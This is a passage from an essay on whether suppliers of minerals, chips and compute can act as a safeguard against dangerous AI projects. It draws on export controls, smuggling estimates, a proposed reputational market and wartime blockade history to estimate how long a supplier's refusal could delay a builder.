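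In all four cases, the ore is spread more widely than the mines, and the mines are spread more widely than the refineries. China refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt but has 1.3 percent of the reserves. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces almost none of either.

Gallium occurs in traces wherever there is bauxite and has no deposits of its own. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived. According to one assessment that Akimitsu cites, existing flows of bauxite and zinc ore could yield five times current world production.

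A country that controls a mineral today mostly does so because it built refineries and others closed theirs. Other countries can rebuild theirs, although a private company may hesitate if the dominant producer can cut prices until the newcomer fails. Governments can reduce that risk by guaranteeing a minimum price or promising to buy the output. Rebuilding still takes years, and it is much easier for some minerals than for others. Gallium needs only extra equipment at existing alumina plants, while rare earths need new refineries. Cobalt ore itself is concentrated, with half the world's total in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

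A country that restricts exports of a mineral gives the affected buyers a reason to end its control over their supply. China began to require licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Since then, projects to recover the metal have started or been discussed in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States.

### New chips and installed chips

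If suppliers refuse to sell to a builder, it can't get new chips, but it can still use the ones it already has, and AI chips generally keep working for several years.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An H100-equivalent, the unit used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, is the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Because data centres need time to install the chips they buy, probably 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at that point.

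Annual deliveries of AI chips are also large compared with the installed stock. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures show that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If growth would otherwise have continued at that rate, a year without deliveries anywhere would leave the world with 1/2.6, or 38 percent, of the capacity it would have had, a reduction of 62 percent. At the 2025 pace, when capacity tripled, the reduction would be 67 percent.

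That calculation treats every delivered chip as if it were already running. With a delay between delivery and use, data centres would go on installing chips after deliveries had stopped:

| Delay between delivery and use | Running compute after a one-year halt, compared with the first day | Compared with uninterrupted growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | 62% lower |
| Three months | 27% higher | 51% lower |
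| Six months | 61% higher | 38% lower |

A one-year halt would thus leave the world with roughly 40 to 60 percent less compute than expected, but at least as much as it had at the start. The shortfall would be larger for running AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, largely because of newer chips, so a halt that took effect without delay would leave it 78 percent below the expected level.

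The effect of a halt also depends on where in the chain it begins. If TSMC stopped packaging AI chips, deliveries would stop after about two months, the typical time between packaging a chip and selling it. Existing stock could delay this further, since Nvidia reportedly had some 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines, chip production would not fall at first, because TSMC would keep using the machines it has. The halt would only keep its factories from expanding. Although ASML has the most complete monopoly in the chain, refusing to sell new machines is one of the slowest ways to stop a project.

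Wear would reduce the stock slowly. At 2.6-fold annual growth, chips more than two years old make up only about 15 percent of the total. Even if every chip failed on its third birthday, a one-year halt in supply would remove at most that 15 percent. A two-year halt would remove 38 percent, and a three-year halt would remove everything. Many chips last longer, so a supplier trying to shut down existing capacity only by refusing to sell would have to wait several years.

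A halt aimed at one developer could hurt it more. OpenAI's compute grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, so a freeze on new chips throughout 2025 would have left it with less than a quarter of the compute it reached. But a developer that cannot get new chips can rent existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's running total at the end of 2025, so others have a great deal they could rent out. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre, Colossus 1, from its competitor xAI. The deal covered around 300,000 H100-equivalents and did not need a chipmaker's consent.

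A dangerous project may also need only a small part of the stock. When Colossus 1 became the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024, it had the computing power of 100,000 H100s, about 0.6 percent of the 16 million that may have been running at the end of 2025. Developers can also improve their methods to train better models on the same hardware. A chip supplier's veto therefore works best against a builder who has not yet bought much compute and cannot rent it, while it mainly slows the growth of established developers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) accordingly proposes that inspectors count the chips already in data centres as well as track new ones from the factory.

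## When suppliers refuse

A chokepoint works as a safeguard only when the supplier who controls it refuses to sell. A government can ban the sale, or the supplier can refuse on its own. Governments have imposed most of the refusals in the chip trade, as with the American controls on sales to China.

### How a government makes suppliers refuse

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced an export control rule meant to stop China from buying the most advanced chips and from making its own. Earlier American controls had mostly singled out particular companies, such as the telecommunications firm Huawei. According to *The United States Announces Export Controls*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan had explained the change a few weeks before, saying that the United States used to be content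 to stay a couple of generations ahead but now had to keep as large a lead as possible.

The rule requires a licence to send China supercomputers, listed AI chips, advanced chipmaking equipment or the related software, even from a third country. Exporters also need one for any item they know will end up in a Chinese supercomputer or an advanced Chinese chip factory. American citizens and companies may not help such factories without a licence, and many American executives and engineers in China's chip industry resigned or lost their posts within weeks.

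The foreign direct product rule is the part of American export law that matters most for a global value chain. The law ordinarily covers goods that come from the United States. This rule extends it to goods made abroad if they are the "direct product" of certain American software or technology, or if the equipment that made them was itself such a product. For example, if a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan, the chip never enters the United States. TSMC still needs an American licence to deliver it, because American design software and machines helped to make it. Since all high-end chips have some connection to the United States, the American government can claim a say over nearly every one, and in effect it makes a decision that several foreign suppliers would otherwise make separately.

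Foreign toolmakers can avoid the rule by designing American technology out of their machines. ASML and ASM International in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan make equipment that advanced factories need. If they had built machines without American technology and sold them to China, the rule would have failed, and American toolmakers would have lost their Chinese sales for nothing. The United States therefore needed Dutch and Japanese consent. *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that the United States could not get that consent through the existing forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, because its members decide by consensus and Russia is a member. The United States instead negotiated directly with the two governments, which agreed in January 2023 to limit their exports.

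The controls had an immediate effect. China's imports of chipmaking equipment were down 40 percent in November 2022. The controls also had exceptions from the start. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix received one-year licences covering their operations in China.

Refusing to supply a technology depends partly on surprise, because a buyer who sees a ban coming can stock up. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), an audit for Congress, notes that BIS put its three main chip rules into force before the public had finished commenting on them, partly to prevent stockpiling. This has only partly worked. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that slow drafting of rules can warn firms, and that temporary licences can let sales continue for a while afterwards. China also has a counter-rule, a condition of a 2020 antitrust approval that requires Nvidia to let Chinese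 customers buy a year's supply of its chips.

### Four years of changing terms

The refusal has not stayed the same for long.

| Date | Change in American policy | Effect on Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| 2023 | New thresholds catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Tighter |
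| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | None, since BIS never enforced it |
| First half of 2025 | Licences required for Nvidia's H20 chip and for chip design software | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Licence requirement for design software lifted | Looser |
| August 2025 | H20 and AMD's MI308 approved for sale | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's more powerful H200 | Looser |
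| November 2026 | Licences required for renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The changes of 2025 were made largely for trade concessions and revenue, and had little to do with how dangerous anyone thought Chinese AI was. BIS lifted its limits on design software in return for China's agreement to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. In August 2025 it approved sales of the H20 and MI308 chips to China on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. Some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions. The revenue terms may also be illegal, because the US Constitution bars taxes on exports and a statute forbids BIS to charge for licences. Economists warn that the holder of a veto may sell its consent. This applies to governments too, and a government that earns money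 from each sale has a reason to keep approving them.

A similar bargain covered the H200. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began to review applications one by one. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips travelled through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

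For months, hardly any of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August, ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, had received about 10,000 each (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland, and Beijing was issuing its own import licences case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). A sale now needed both governments' consent, and the Chinese government was partly responsible for the delays.

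Sales then rose quickly and stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, not far short of the 100,000 that Colossus 1 had in 2024. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping them. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

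### Closing the rental route

A Chinese company that cannot import chips can rent them in a data centre abroad. Controls on shipments did not stop this, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted to restrict it on 19 November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports.

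The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS adds up the computing power across data centres that are linked to work as one. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1 percent of what Colossus 1 had in 2024. That is far too little to train a frontier model, though a customer might try to rent just under the limit from several unconnected providers.

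Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems run by online shops and social media companies, because BIS does not consider them the same kind of threat.

Like the controls before it, this rule sorts customers by nationality. A Chinese laboratory needs permission to rent a thousand H100s and an American one does not, regardless of how careful either is. Nationality may be a reasonable guide for BIS's stated concern, the use of AI by foreign militaries and intelligence services, but the rule does not restrain reckless developers in the United States.

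### Do firms refuse on their own?

The chip industry shows little sign of suppliers refusing to sell. When BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100 in 2022, the company designed two versions for China, the A800 and H800, by cutting the speed of the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. After BIS set new thresholds in 2023 that covered those chips, Nvidia brought out the H20. Nvidia was legally selling as much as the rules allowed. As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang argued openly that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States.

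Nvidia's halt that month looks more like a voluntary refusal, since the company had licences and stopped anyway, but it probably acted with Washington in mind. The halt came one day after BIS filed its new rule for publication and on the same day that Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls. The new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia said nothing in public to suggest that it had judged any customer's project dangerous.

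Outside the chip industry, two cases show what happens when firms do refuse a government.

**Drugs for executions.** Until about 2010, most American states that carried out executions began the lethal injection with sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic. Its only American maker, Hospira, planned to move production to Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that the drug would not be used in executions. Hospira could not give one and left the market in January 2011. States switched to pentobarbital, another sedative, and within months its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, stopped distributors from supplying it to prisons. The European Union also tightened its export rules for such drugs that year. In 2016 Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, barred sales of its own products for executions, as more than twenty other companies already had.

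The states looked for substitutes. Some bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, small businesses that mix drugs to order. Others used different sedatives, and many passed laws that keep suppliers' names secret. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025. Executions in the United States fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, though the fall also had other causes, including fewer death sentences. The number rose to more than 40 in 2025.

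Manufacturers' refusal to sell the drugs delayed executions in South Carolina by more than a decade, until suppliers could sell anonymously. The state executed nobody from 2011 until 2024, and its officials blamed the shortage of drugs. In 2023 it passed a law keeping suppliers' names secret. It then found a supplier of pentobarbital, and executions resumed the next year. For some dangerous technologies, a delay that long would be a great success.

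Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. It would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly rejected this demand. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors.

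Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department and said the agreement contained similar limits. Anthropic went to court. In the first rulings that spring, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, while an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

Anthropic had competitors, so its refusal could not keep advanced AI from the military, although it may have influenced the terms that others asked for. The buyer was also the US government, which could do the company far more damage than the loss of the contract. It has much more power over an American AI developer than a prison service has over a Danish drug company whose sedative it needs. Suppliers are therefore likely to find their own government the hardest buyer to refuse.

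### Rönn's reputational market

Rönn wants to give suppliers an incentive to refuse. Bets in his reputational market would give every company a score, and a company that traded with a low scorer would lower its own score.

The score begins with surveys that ask participants what they value for its own sake, such as well-being or freedom, and how to measure it. Their answers determine how much weight each measure gets. Participants then bet on how a company will affect each measure. The market's prices give a probability for each possible outcome, and multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding up the results gives an expected value, E. The score is the weighted sum

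score = w_1 × E_1 + w_2 × E_2 + …

In Rönn's example, bettors expect an imaginary oil company to emit 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and people to lose 1,053 years of healthy life to its pollution. With a weight of 0.05 for each million tonnes and 0.1 for each thousand years, the score is 0.3 × 0.05 + 1.053 × 0.1 = 0.1203. Both items are harms, so a higher score here is worse. A real score would have to subtract them from any good the company does.

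Companies may hide the facts that bettors need to settle their bets. Rönn suggests that participants vote on which disclosures matter most. Publishing those disclosures would temporarily raise a company's score, while withholding them would bring a penalty that grew as the settlement date approached.

This could work for emissions, which occur every year, but it is harder for catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that an AI company enables a major terrorist attack this year at 1 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. There will probably be no attack, and we will learn little about which forecaster was right. If people bet on the end of civilisation and it happens, nobody will be able to collect the winnings.

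The weights are another difficulty, because a score based on people's stated values might give little weight to distant or global harms. Rönn cites a survey of more than 2,100 people by Spencer Greenberg of Clearer Thinking, in which reducing global suffering ranked fifteenth among their values and only 19 percent placed high importance on it. However, a catastrophe would also damage things that people ranked higher, such as control over their own lives.

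### From pension funds to an AI company

Rönn imagines a company, Irresponsible AI Inc., whose score drops when bettors come to think it will probably enable a terrorist attack. TSMC, which makes its chips, now risks a lower score too. If TSMC keeps supplying the company, ASML also risks a lower score, and could lose the pension fund money that Rönn thinks it needs to develop new lithography machines. ASML therefore presses TSMC to drop the customer, TSMC does so, and Irresponsible AI must reform or lose ground to competitors that can still get chips.

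Someone at the top of the chain has to care about the score for its own sake. Rönn chooses pension funds because they manage $51 trillion in OECD countries alone and have duties to the public. He cites carbon accounting as evidence that such pressure can work. Companies that want to reach net zero must get their suppliers to cut emissions, and clients of Normative, the carbon accounting company he founded, have invited an average of 19 suppliers each to its platform. But a supplier gives up much less by joining a platform than by turning away a large customer.

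The link from the pension funds to ASML looks weakest. ASML is very profitable and can pay for research out of its sales. When a pension fund sells ASML shares, another investor buys them, and the company loses no cash. Large shareholders can still influence ASML by voting against directors and challenging management at annual meetings, but they cannot cut off its funding as a bank could with a struggling firm.

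ASML's threat against TSMC is also costly to carry out, because very few companies buy EUV machines and TSMC is one of the most important. TSMC might reasonably doubt that ASML would give up so much business over one AI developer.

If the links did hold, a shared score would lead competing suppliers to turn away the same customer at once, but they would all make the same mistake whenever the score was wrong.

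### What existing ratings suggest

Investors already use ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, and Rönn concedes that these work badly. He cites research in which agencies' ratings of the same companies had an average correlation of only 54 percent, and in some cases as little as 13.9 percent. Credit ratings from the three main agencies correlate at 94 to 96 percent. Squaring these correlations shows that one agency's ESG ratings can account for about 29 percent of the variation in another's, compared with 88 to 92 percent for credit ratings.

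Much of the disagreement comes from the weights. Sustainalytics gives greenhouse gas emissions 24 times the weight that another agency, Refinitiv, does. Companies can also improve their ratings with policies and promises instead of results. Rönn notes that the electric carmaker Tesla has scored below the oil company Shell.

Rönn expects a market to do better because it would pay people for correctly forecasting outcomes. That should help with unkept promises, but it would help less with setting the weights, because no outcome can show whether a tonne of carbon should count for more than a year of healthy life. Credit agencies agree largely because they all try to predict whether a borrower will repay. A reputational market limited to one well-defined danger might come closer to that level of agreement than a score meant to cover everything people value.

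### Who would bear the lost sales?

A supplier that cares only about profit will compare what it loses by refusing with what it loses by selling. Let s be the share of its profit that comes from the customer in question. Refusing costs it s. Selling costs it some fraction c of the profit from everyone else, through a lower score, boycotts or fines. Refusal pays only if

c > s / (1 − s)

Refusing a customer that brings in 1 percent of profits makes financial sense if selling to it would cost the supplier about 1 percent of its other profits. The threshold rises to 25 percent for a customer that brings in 20 percent, and to all of its other profits for one that brings in half. This fits the drug companies, since executions were a tiny market that caused them great embarrassment. It is discouraging for AI, where the developers that most need watching are often the ones that buy the most compute.

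When AI chips are scarce, a chipmaker may lose almost nothing by refusing a customer, because it can sell the same chips to another buyer. A slump would test its willingness to refuse, because factories would have spare capacity and the rejected customer might be the only one still ordering.

The formula also works only if people find out about the sale. Between 2015 and 2021, Cadence sold its chip design software to China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS had put the university on its list of restricted buyers in 2015 over its links to supercomputing for nuclear work. Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 and paid about $213 million in penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service. The company faced a legal ban as well as a risk to its reputation, yet the penalty came ten years after the first sales.

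### How much gets through

Even a firm refusal by suppliers fails if smugglers can deliver the goods. All figures for smuggled AI chips are estimates with wide margins. In a 2025 report for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were on average as powerful as an H100, they would equal about a third of the compute OpenAI had at the end of that year.

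A newer, larger estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, whose data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This would be roughly a million chips if each one, with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, as an H100 does. Newer models draw more power but do more computing per watt, so the number of chips could be lower and their total computing power higher. A million H100s would equal about 60 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

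If these estimates are roughly right, the controls have made AI chips scarcer and more expensive in China without keeping them out. A million chips spread over many buyers may not give any one of them enough for a frontier project, but a government determined to build something dangerous could gather them in one place.

Enforcement has recovered few of the diverted chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a guilty plea in a case that involved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and the seizure of more than $50 million in chips and cash. At $30,000 a chip, $160 million is about 5,300 chips, or about 4 percent of the middle estimate for 2024 alone. Other investigations are still open. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled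 an inquiry into chips diverted through Singapore.

Renting chips abroad was legal for most of this period, so it left more records, but there is no good public count of the chips involved. The best indication is the amount of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the rules changed. SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of it by 5 December 2026, about two weeks after the new licence requirement took effect. Some of this business may go ahead under licence, and some may have stalled for other reasons.

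Suppliers have more control over rented chips than smuggled ones. A chip smuggled into China will keep working whatever its maker decides, but a rented chip stays with the data centre's owner, who can cut off a customer even after years of service. BIS now requires owners to do this if they fail to get a licence by 17 February 2027.

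## Why cutting off one input rarely stops production for good

Even if every supplier refuses and no smuggler gets through, a builder can look for ways to do without the missing input. Governments at war have often had to do this because their enemies blockaded their ports and bombed their factories. Their experience is the longest record of how such attempts turn out, although a blockade differs from a supplier's refusal in several ways.

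The economist Mançur Olson studied this record in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963). He argued that no good is essential in itself. Every good has many uses, only some of them essential, and people can usually meet an essential need in more than one way. A column on the economics website VoxEU quotes him as writing that it is the "type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". When fuel runs short, for example, a government can stop Sunday drives and keep ambulances running.

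### Britain's food supply

Before the Second World War, Britain imported nearly two-thirds of the calories its people ate, so it seemed easy to starve. In 1899 the banker Ivan Bloch estimated that England would run out of food after three months of war (Mark Harrison, *Economic Warfare*, 2023). In the First World War, German naval leaders expected six months of unrestricted submarine attacks to force Britain to surrender.

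Britain survived both world wars without famine. By 1942 it was importing food at half the rate of the first months of the Second World War, yet calories per person had hardly changed. Death rates among children and adult civilians were lower than in 1939. The government rationed meat, sugar and other foods it could treat as luxuries, but it did not ration bread or potatoes at any point in the war.

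Farmers ploughed up land that had not been worth planting in peacetime. People ate less meat and more bread and potatoes, which need far less land per calorie. Britain's large merchant fleet had also carried many goods that the country could do without, so a smaller fleet could still bring in the essentials. Besides substitution, Britain relied on naval escorts, which kept many of the food ships from being sunk.

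Britain's wealth helped it because a rich country has more inessential uses of a scarce input to give up. Some poorer countries went hungry even though they had grown nearly all their own food. A supplier's refusal is therefore likely to hurt a rich builder less than a poor one.

### The raids on Schweinfurt

Tanks and aircraft need ball bearings, which let moving parts turn with little friction. In 1943, factories around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. The Combined Chiefs of Staff's *Plan for Combined Bomber Offensive from the United Kingdom* (1943) estimated that bombing a few selected targets could eliminate 76 percent of ball bearing production. It predicted "immediate and critical repercussions" for nearly all modern weapons.

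The estimate drew on work by a committee of American analysts. According to *The CBO Plan*, a chapter of the official American history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the analysts believed that German factories kept no stocks of bearings and that shortages would begin within a month. They based much of their analysis on how American industry worked. The committee included a J. P. Morgan banker and a historian but no specialist in industrial engineering.

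American bombers first hit Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943. By September, output there had fallen to 35 percent of its earlier level. If the other half of German production continued as before, national supply fell by about a third. A second raid in October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and did not return for four months.

After the war, investigators from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) examined the industry's records, questioned German officials, and found no evidence that the raids had "any measurable effect on essential war production". The Germans had used up stocks that the planners thought did not exist, and had redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing. Many machines had never needed ball bearings, because plain bearings, in which one smooth surface slides on another, worked well enough. An official with unlimited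 priority over workers and materials spread production over more sites. The bombs had damaged buildings much more than the machine tools inside them. By autumn 1944, output had returned to its pre-raid level.

One German under interrogation disagreed, saying that destroying the bearings industry would have brought arms production to a standstill within four months, according to a transcript published by EUCMH (2022), a military history website. But he was describing a campaign that, unlike the actual one, destroyed the whole industry and struck too quickly for repairs. According to another chapter of *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, few people on the Allied side understood in 1943 that they would have to hit the same factories again within weeks.

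### When substitution ran out

The Allies did repeat their attacks on Germany's synthetic oil plants, which turned coal into fuel. These plants were already a substitute, because Germany had very little oil of its own. Their output fell from 316,000 tons a month when the attacks began in May 1944 to 17,000 by September. As many as 350,000 workers repaired and rebuilt the plants, and the largest, Leuna, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid. The Allies had to attack Leuna 22 times to hold it to an average of 9 percent of capacity. The plants were too large and complex to split up as the Germans had split up bearing production. In early 1945, the Germans massed 1,200 tanks to stop the Soviet advance, but the tanks ran out of fuel and Soviet troops overran them.

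Olson himself used German oil to show that substitution has limits. It tends to fail when the loss is nearly complete and outlasts the stocks. It is less certain how much the oil raids contributed to Germany's defeat. The American investigators wished the raids had started sooner, while the British investigators thought that bombing the railways did more, because it kept the remaining supplies from reaching factories and armies.

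If the builder sets up its own factory, a supplier who refuses to sell can at most withhold the machines and materials that the factory needs. It cannot shut the factory down again each time it reopens, the way the bombers did at Leuna.

### Three centuries of blockades and sanctions

Most research on economic warfare concerns Germany in the two world wars. *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2025) covers a longer period, using eight case studies by teams of historians and economists.

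| Case | Economic measures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and France, 1688–1815 | Raids on shipping, later blockade | Settled only after Britain joined the land war in Europe |
| American Civil War | The South withheld cotton; the North blockaded the South | Britain did not give in to the cotton embargo; the blockade helped the Northern armies |
| First World War | Britain and Germany blockaded each other | Britain adapted; Germany gave way under blockade and fighting together |
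| Italy, 1935–36 | League of Nations sanctions | Weakly enforced and soon dropped; Italy moved closer to Germany |
| Japan, 1930s to 1945 | Sanctions, then a submarine blockade | Japan widened the war, then lost it as its economy collapsed |
| Britain and Germany, Second World War | Blockade and bombing | Both adapted; Germany's war effort collapsed in 1944–45 as Allied armies closed in |
| Communist countries in the Cold War | Western embargo on arms and advanced technology | Small economic effects and no substantial political ones |
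| Rhodesia and South Africa | United Nations sanctions | Trade found new routes; white rule ended after decades of sanctions and internal resistance |

The target adapted in all eight cases, and the measures never brought immediate success. Broadberry and Harrison warn against concluding that the measures did nothing, because adapting uses up resources. A country under attack first draws down its stocks and cuts inessential uses. If the attack goes on, each further saving requires a greater sacrifice, until civilians have little left to give up. The economy may seem unharmed from outside for years and then fail quickly.

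The American South's cotton embargo most resembles a supplier veto. Its leaders withheld cotton because they believed Britain could not manage without it and would have to take their side. But although the South had a large share of the market, it did not control a chokepoint, because Britain had other sources.

The Cold War embargo comes closest to today's export controls, because it was meant to keep advanced technology from a rival. Both the embargo and the industrial espionage that communist countries used in response had only small economic effects. Inefficient planning hurt those countries' economies much more than the embargo did. But these findings are about whole economies, and an embargo that hardly slows a country's growth could still delay a particular weapon by years.

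These eight cases may also make economic pressure look weaker than it is, because a threat that works at once leaves little for historians to study. Harrison mentions that Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925 backed down when the League threatened sanctions. Both were small states facing a much stronger coalition.

### Why blockade is slow, and why it needs armies

Harrison attributes the slowness to the time attackers need to build up their forces and to the target's stocks and substitutes. The build-up took years in both world wars. In the First, half of the Allied and neutral shipping that Germany sank went down after the 33rd month of a 52-month war. In the Second, half of the bombs that the Allies dropped on the German economy fell after the 60th month of 68. A supplier can avoid this delay because it can stop selling in a day, but the target's stocks and substitutes will still slow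 the effect.

He also finds that blockade works mainly alongside fighting. Between 1913 and 1917, the food available to Germans fell by about 40 trillion calories a year. Lost imports accounted for about 11 trillion of that. The other 29 trillion came from falling output on Germany's own farms, which had lost men, horses and fertiliser to the war effort. Harrison's earlier paper, *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* (2020), finds no case of economic warfare replacing combat.

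A builder in peacetime is in a much better position than Germany was in 1917. It can put its workers and money into replacing the input and buy everything else as usual. Rönn's safeguard only has to stop one project, which is easier than winning a war, but one project is also easier to keep supplied. A government can give it first claim on whatever supply remains and leave the shortage to everyone else. Broadberry and Harrison call this the displacement effect. British investigators measured it by comparing 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had largely escaped bombing. Total output in the heavily bombed towns fell about 14 percent short, but war production only 6 percent.

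A powerful target may also fight for what it can no longer buy. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor after the United States restricted its oil.

### The arithmetic of substitution

Economists often describe substitution with this formula:

Y = [a·x^r + (1 − a)·z^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, x is the supply of the input in question, and z is the supply of everything else, each scaled to a normal level of 1. The input's normal share of total cost is a. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily producers can change their mix of inputs. If σ is 2, a 1 percent rise in the input's relative price leads them to use about 2 percent less of it relative to everything else.

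Suppose an input makes up 5 percent of costs, and a refusal cuts its supply by 90 percent while everything else stays the same. Then a = 0.05, x = 0.1 and z = 1. If σ is 0.5, r is −1, and output is

Y = [0.05 × 0.1^(−1) + 0.95]^(−1) = 1/1.45 ≈ 0.69

or 69 percent of normal. The same steps give the other figures below.

| Supply lost | Output if σ = 0.2 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
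| 10% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 50% | 87% | 95% | 97% |
| 90% | 21% | 69% | 93% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

As Olson argued, a small cut in an input's supply does little harm, however hard the input is to replace, because producers give up the least valuable uses first. If bearings made up 5 percent of costs, losing a third of them, as Germany did after the first raid, would leave output at about 96 percent even if the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 0.2.

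The Allied planners reasoned as if σ were zero. Production would then need its inputs in fixed proportions, so losing 90 percent of one input would cut output by 90 percent. Olson criticised economic models that assume this, because they make almost any input look like a chokepoint.

When a cut is deep and σ is low, however, the last few percent of supply add a great deal to output, so even modest smuggling can keep a project going. With σ at 0.2, a builder who obtains a tenth of its normal supply produces 21 percent of normal output instead of nothing.

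### Why a veto buys time

σ usually rises with time. The day after a refusal, the builder is stuck with machines designed around the missing input. Within months engineers can change some of the designs, and within years the builder can put up new factories or develop another method.

Suppose σ is 0.2 in the first year after a 90 percent cut, 0.5 in the second and 2 in the third. Output is then 21 percent of normal in the first year, 69 percent in the second and 93 percent in the third. A project that needed one year of normal output would take about two years and one month, a delay of 13 months. If σ stayed at 0.2, the same project would take nearly five years. The length of the delay depends mostly on how fast σ rises.

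Stocks postpone the start of the delay, because x does not fall until they run out. The search for a substitute also takes workers and money. If it took enough of both to lower z to 0.8, output in the third year would be about 75 percent instead of 93 percent.

The formula measures only quantity. A substitute that works badly may be good enough for a truck but useless for a product that has to meet a strict standard.

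### What makes an input slow to replace

Substitution was easy in Olson's examples partly because British farmers already knew how to grow potatoes and German engineers already knew how to make several kinds of bearings. A frontier technology may have only one method that works, and the people who have mastered it may all work for a few companies. If so, σ could stay low for many years, and the wartime record would make a veto look weaker than it is.

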